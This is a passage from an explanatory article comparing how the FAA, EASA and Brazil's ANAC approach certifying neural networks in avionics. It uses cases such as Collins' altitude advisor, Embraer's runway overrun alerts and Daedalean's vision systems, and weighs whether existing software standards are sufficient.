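EASA writes general guidance and then applies it to projects, whereas the FAA wants to learn from projects first. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the FAA held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and used what it learned to write its 2024 roadmap. Applicants use the existing certification process. Where that process clearly falls short, they agree on a solution with the FAA in an issue paper, which records how one project will comply.

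The FAA's roadmap has seven principles. The agency wants to work within the existing aviation system, focus on safety, and hold designers rather than the AI responsible for what a system does. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which do not change after training, from "learning" systems, which do, and will approve only learned systems at first. It also plans to start with narrow, low-criticality functions, gain experience on drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights, and rely on industry standards.

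In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence:

- **Precision:** how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended)
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the error in use
- **Confidence:** a statistical measure of how good the output is
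- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all valid inputs

Most of these have counterparts in EASA's objectives on performance, generalisation, stability and data. The definition of behaviour is less satisfactory because it counts whatever the network does with an unfamiliar input inside the ODD as intended. The risk from such inputs therefore has to be accounted for under expected error or data completeness.

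The FAA and EASA differ most over process. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about ED-324's emphasis on how developers build a model, and would rather evaluate the finished model. That evaluation is useful because a well-documented process can still produce a poor network. But evaluators cannot tell from the finished network how often its developers used the test set, and a pass is less convincing after repeated attempts. The FAA therefore needs some of the process records that EASA asks for to interpret its own measurements.

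If the agencies do not agree, manufacturers may have to prepare two sets of evidence for one network. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear this could make some applications uneconomic. However, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the leaders of both agencies will regularly review joint work on certification pathways and flight deck automation.

### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

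The FAA's best-documented case is a small network from the US supplier Collins Aerospace. It suggests an efficient cruising altitude to the crew and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose this function for a trial because the risk is low. The function is at Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company submitted a paper on the network's design and ODD, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and recorded the agreement in an issue paper that applies to several technical standard orders (TSOs), the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. The FAA did not relax any requirements on the grounds that the network was only one part of the software.

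In this case the FAA accepted a means of compliance, which is less than approving a product. The case is also technically easy, since the older algorithm can presumably calculate the right answer for as many inputs as the team wants to check.

### Runway overrun alerts

The clearest approval of a neural network comes from Brazil. On 29 December 2025 the country's aviation authority, ANAC, announced a special condition for AI in aircraft, in connection with its approval of Embraer's runway overrun awareness and alerting system (ROAAS). This Level 1 system warns pilots if the aircraft may be unable to stop on the runway, but it cannot act on the controls.

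Embraer used multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain fully connected networks, and froze them before use. ANAC explains that they calculate quickly and need little memory. The announcement does not describe their inputs, but the underlying physics involves only a few quantities. If an aircraft touches down at speed v and slows at a steady rate a, it needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

An aircraft braking from 65 m/s at 2 m/s² stops in about 1,060 m. A tailwind that adds 5 m/s to the ground speed raises the distance to 1,225 m. Without the tailwind, a slippery runway that cuts the braking to 1.5 m/s² raises it to about 1,410 m. A real system must also allow for the distance flown before touchdown and for the aircraft's configuration, but engineers can still calculate reference answers and test a network against them at very closely spaced inputs.

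EASA may have approved Embraer's ROAAS for the E2 family of airliners after ANAC certified it. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) reported this in July. According to Air Data News' *EASA approves runway overrun warning system for Embraer E2 jets*, the system can now enter service with European operators.

The E2 system is probably the one with the neural networks, but this is not certain, because ANAC named no aircraft model in December and AIN mentions only "predictive algorithms". But Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had already named overrun alerting as a probable first AI application for EASA. If the E2 system does contain the networks, EASA has accepted a trained component on an airliner before finishing its rules.

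### Cameras that look for traffic and runways

Vision systems have made slower progress. Daedalean, EASA's partner in the CoDANN studies, developed a system that finds other aircraft in camera images and assists the single pilot of a light aircraft. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected certification by early 2025. No certificate appears to have been announced.

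Daedalean also worked with the FAA on landing guidance. According to Daedalean, the FAA published a 140-page report on the project in 2022, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. The research included flight tests of a system that uses neural networks to find the runway and guide the aircraft towards it. In *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*, Aviation Week expected the work to help shape certification requirements.

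Flight tests expose a network to effects missing from synthetic images, but they cannot establish the failure rate of an automatic landing. A hundred approaches without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the network fails on fewer than about 3% of approaches in similar conditions. The project is best seen as a way for the FAA to learn what evidence to request.

The US manufacturer Universal Avionics has received an FAA technical standard order (TSO) authorisation for Aperture, a product that manages video from aircraft cameras. AVweb's *Universal Avionics Receives TSO Approval For Aperture* describes it as using machine learning for tasks such as obstacle detection and taxi guidance. A TSO authorisation can cover video equipment without covering every function the maker plans for it, so Aperture's authorisation is weak evidence that the FAA has accepted a learned obstacle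 detector.

### The runway-sign classifier

Researchers have also tested the existing standards on a vision system that nobody has submitted for approval. Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed a network that finds and reads airport signs in camera images. They first applied the standards to it at Level D, where a developer can meet every objective, according to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*.

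They then raised the system to Level C by using two dissimilar networks, each of which needs to meet only Level D. This technique is established for conventional equipment, and it avoids the Level C software objectives that are poorly suited to neural networks. It works only if the networks seldom misread the same sign, and dirt on the lens or worn paint could cause both to misread it. Putting both networks in a single ML constituent would also conflict with EASA's rule against reducing assurance levels within a constituent. The design could therefore satisfy a reading of the existing standards but fail Issue 02.

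### Do frozen, low-criticality networks need a new process?

Supporters of the existing standards point out that Level D does not require structural coverage, so much of the evidence comes from requirements-based tests, which a team can also run on a frozen network. Ford, interviewed in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, sees no need to "reinvent assurance". On this view, engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and effect on safety, whatever technology it uses.

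A long list of new objectives could also require more work than the risk justifies at Level D, where a failure only slightly increases the crew's workload. Useful warnings would reach cockpits later if every developer had to wait for ED-324.

The argument for a new process is that the same number of passed tests supports a weaker conclusion about a trained network than about hand-written code. The landing-gear horn described earlier must sound below 500 feet. If hand-written code passes tests at 499 and 501 feet, a reviewer can read the comparison in the code and conclude that it also works at 300. A trained network that passes the same tests might fail at 300 if its training data had a gap there. The developer therefore has to add evidence about the training data, and DO-178C has no objectives for such evidence.

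Several official bodies consider existing standards inadequate for AI. SAE International's 2021 gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, starts from the premise that they "cannot be reliably used". On its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, the FAA likewise rejects reliance on traditional design assurance, although in its roadmap it prefers existing processes wherever they are adequate. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

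If the requirement for a sign reader mentions rain, DO-178C demands a test in rain, but a single rainy picture could satisfy that demand. The standard doesn't specify how many pictures are enough, or how a reviewer should judge whether their proportions match those in service. This weakens the argument supporters of the existing standards can make that a good set of requirements closes the gap.

In the approvals so far, the legal framework was adequate, but conventional evidence was not enough. Collins stayed within the FAA's existing process but had to describe its system's operational design domain, training data and training procedure, which are the main subjects of learning assurance. ANAC considered a special condition necessary even for small, frozen networks that only warn the pilot.

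For a frozen Level D network with a few numerical inputs and a known correct answer, the existing standards plus evidence about the data are probably enough. An issue paper can specify that evidence without a full new process. The argument weakens quickly for camera images, which can't be tested densely against a reference, and for Level C, where DO-178C begins to require structural coverage. Agreements on individual projects also become a burden as applications multiply. Each agreement depends on the judgement of its negotiators, and the next applicant may not be able to see what they accepted.
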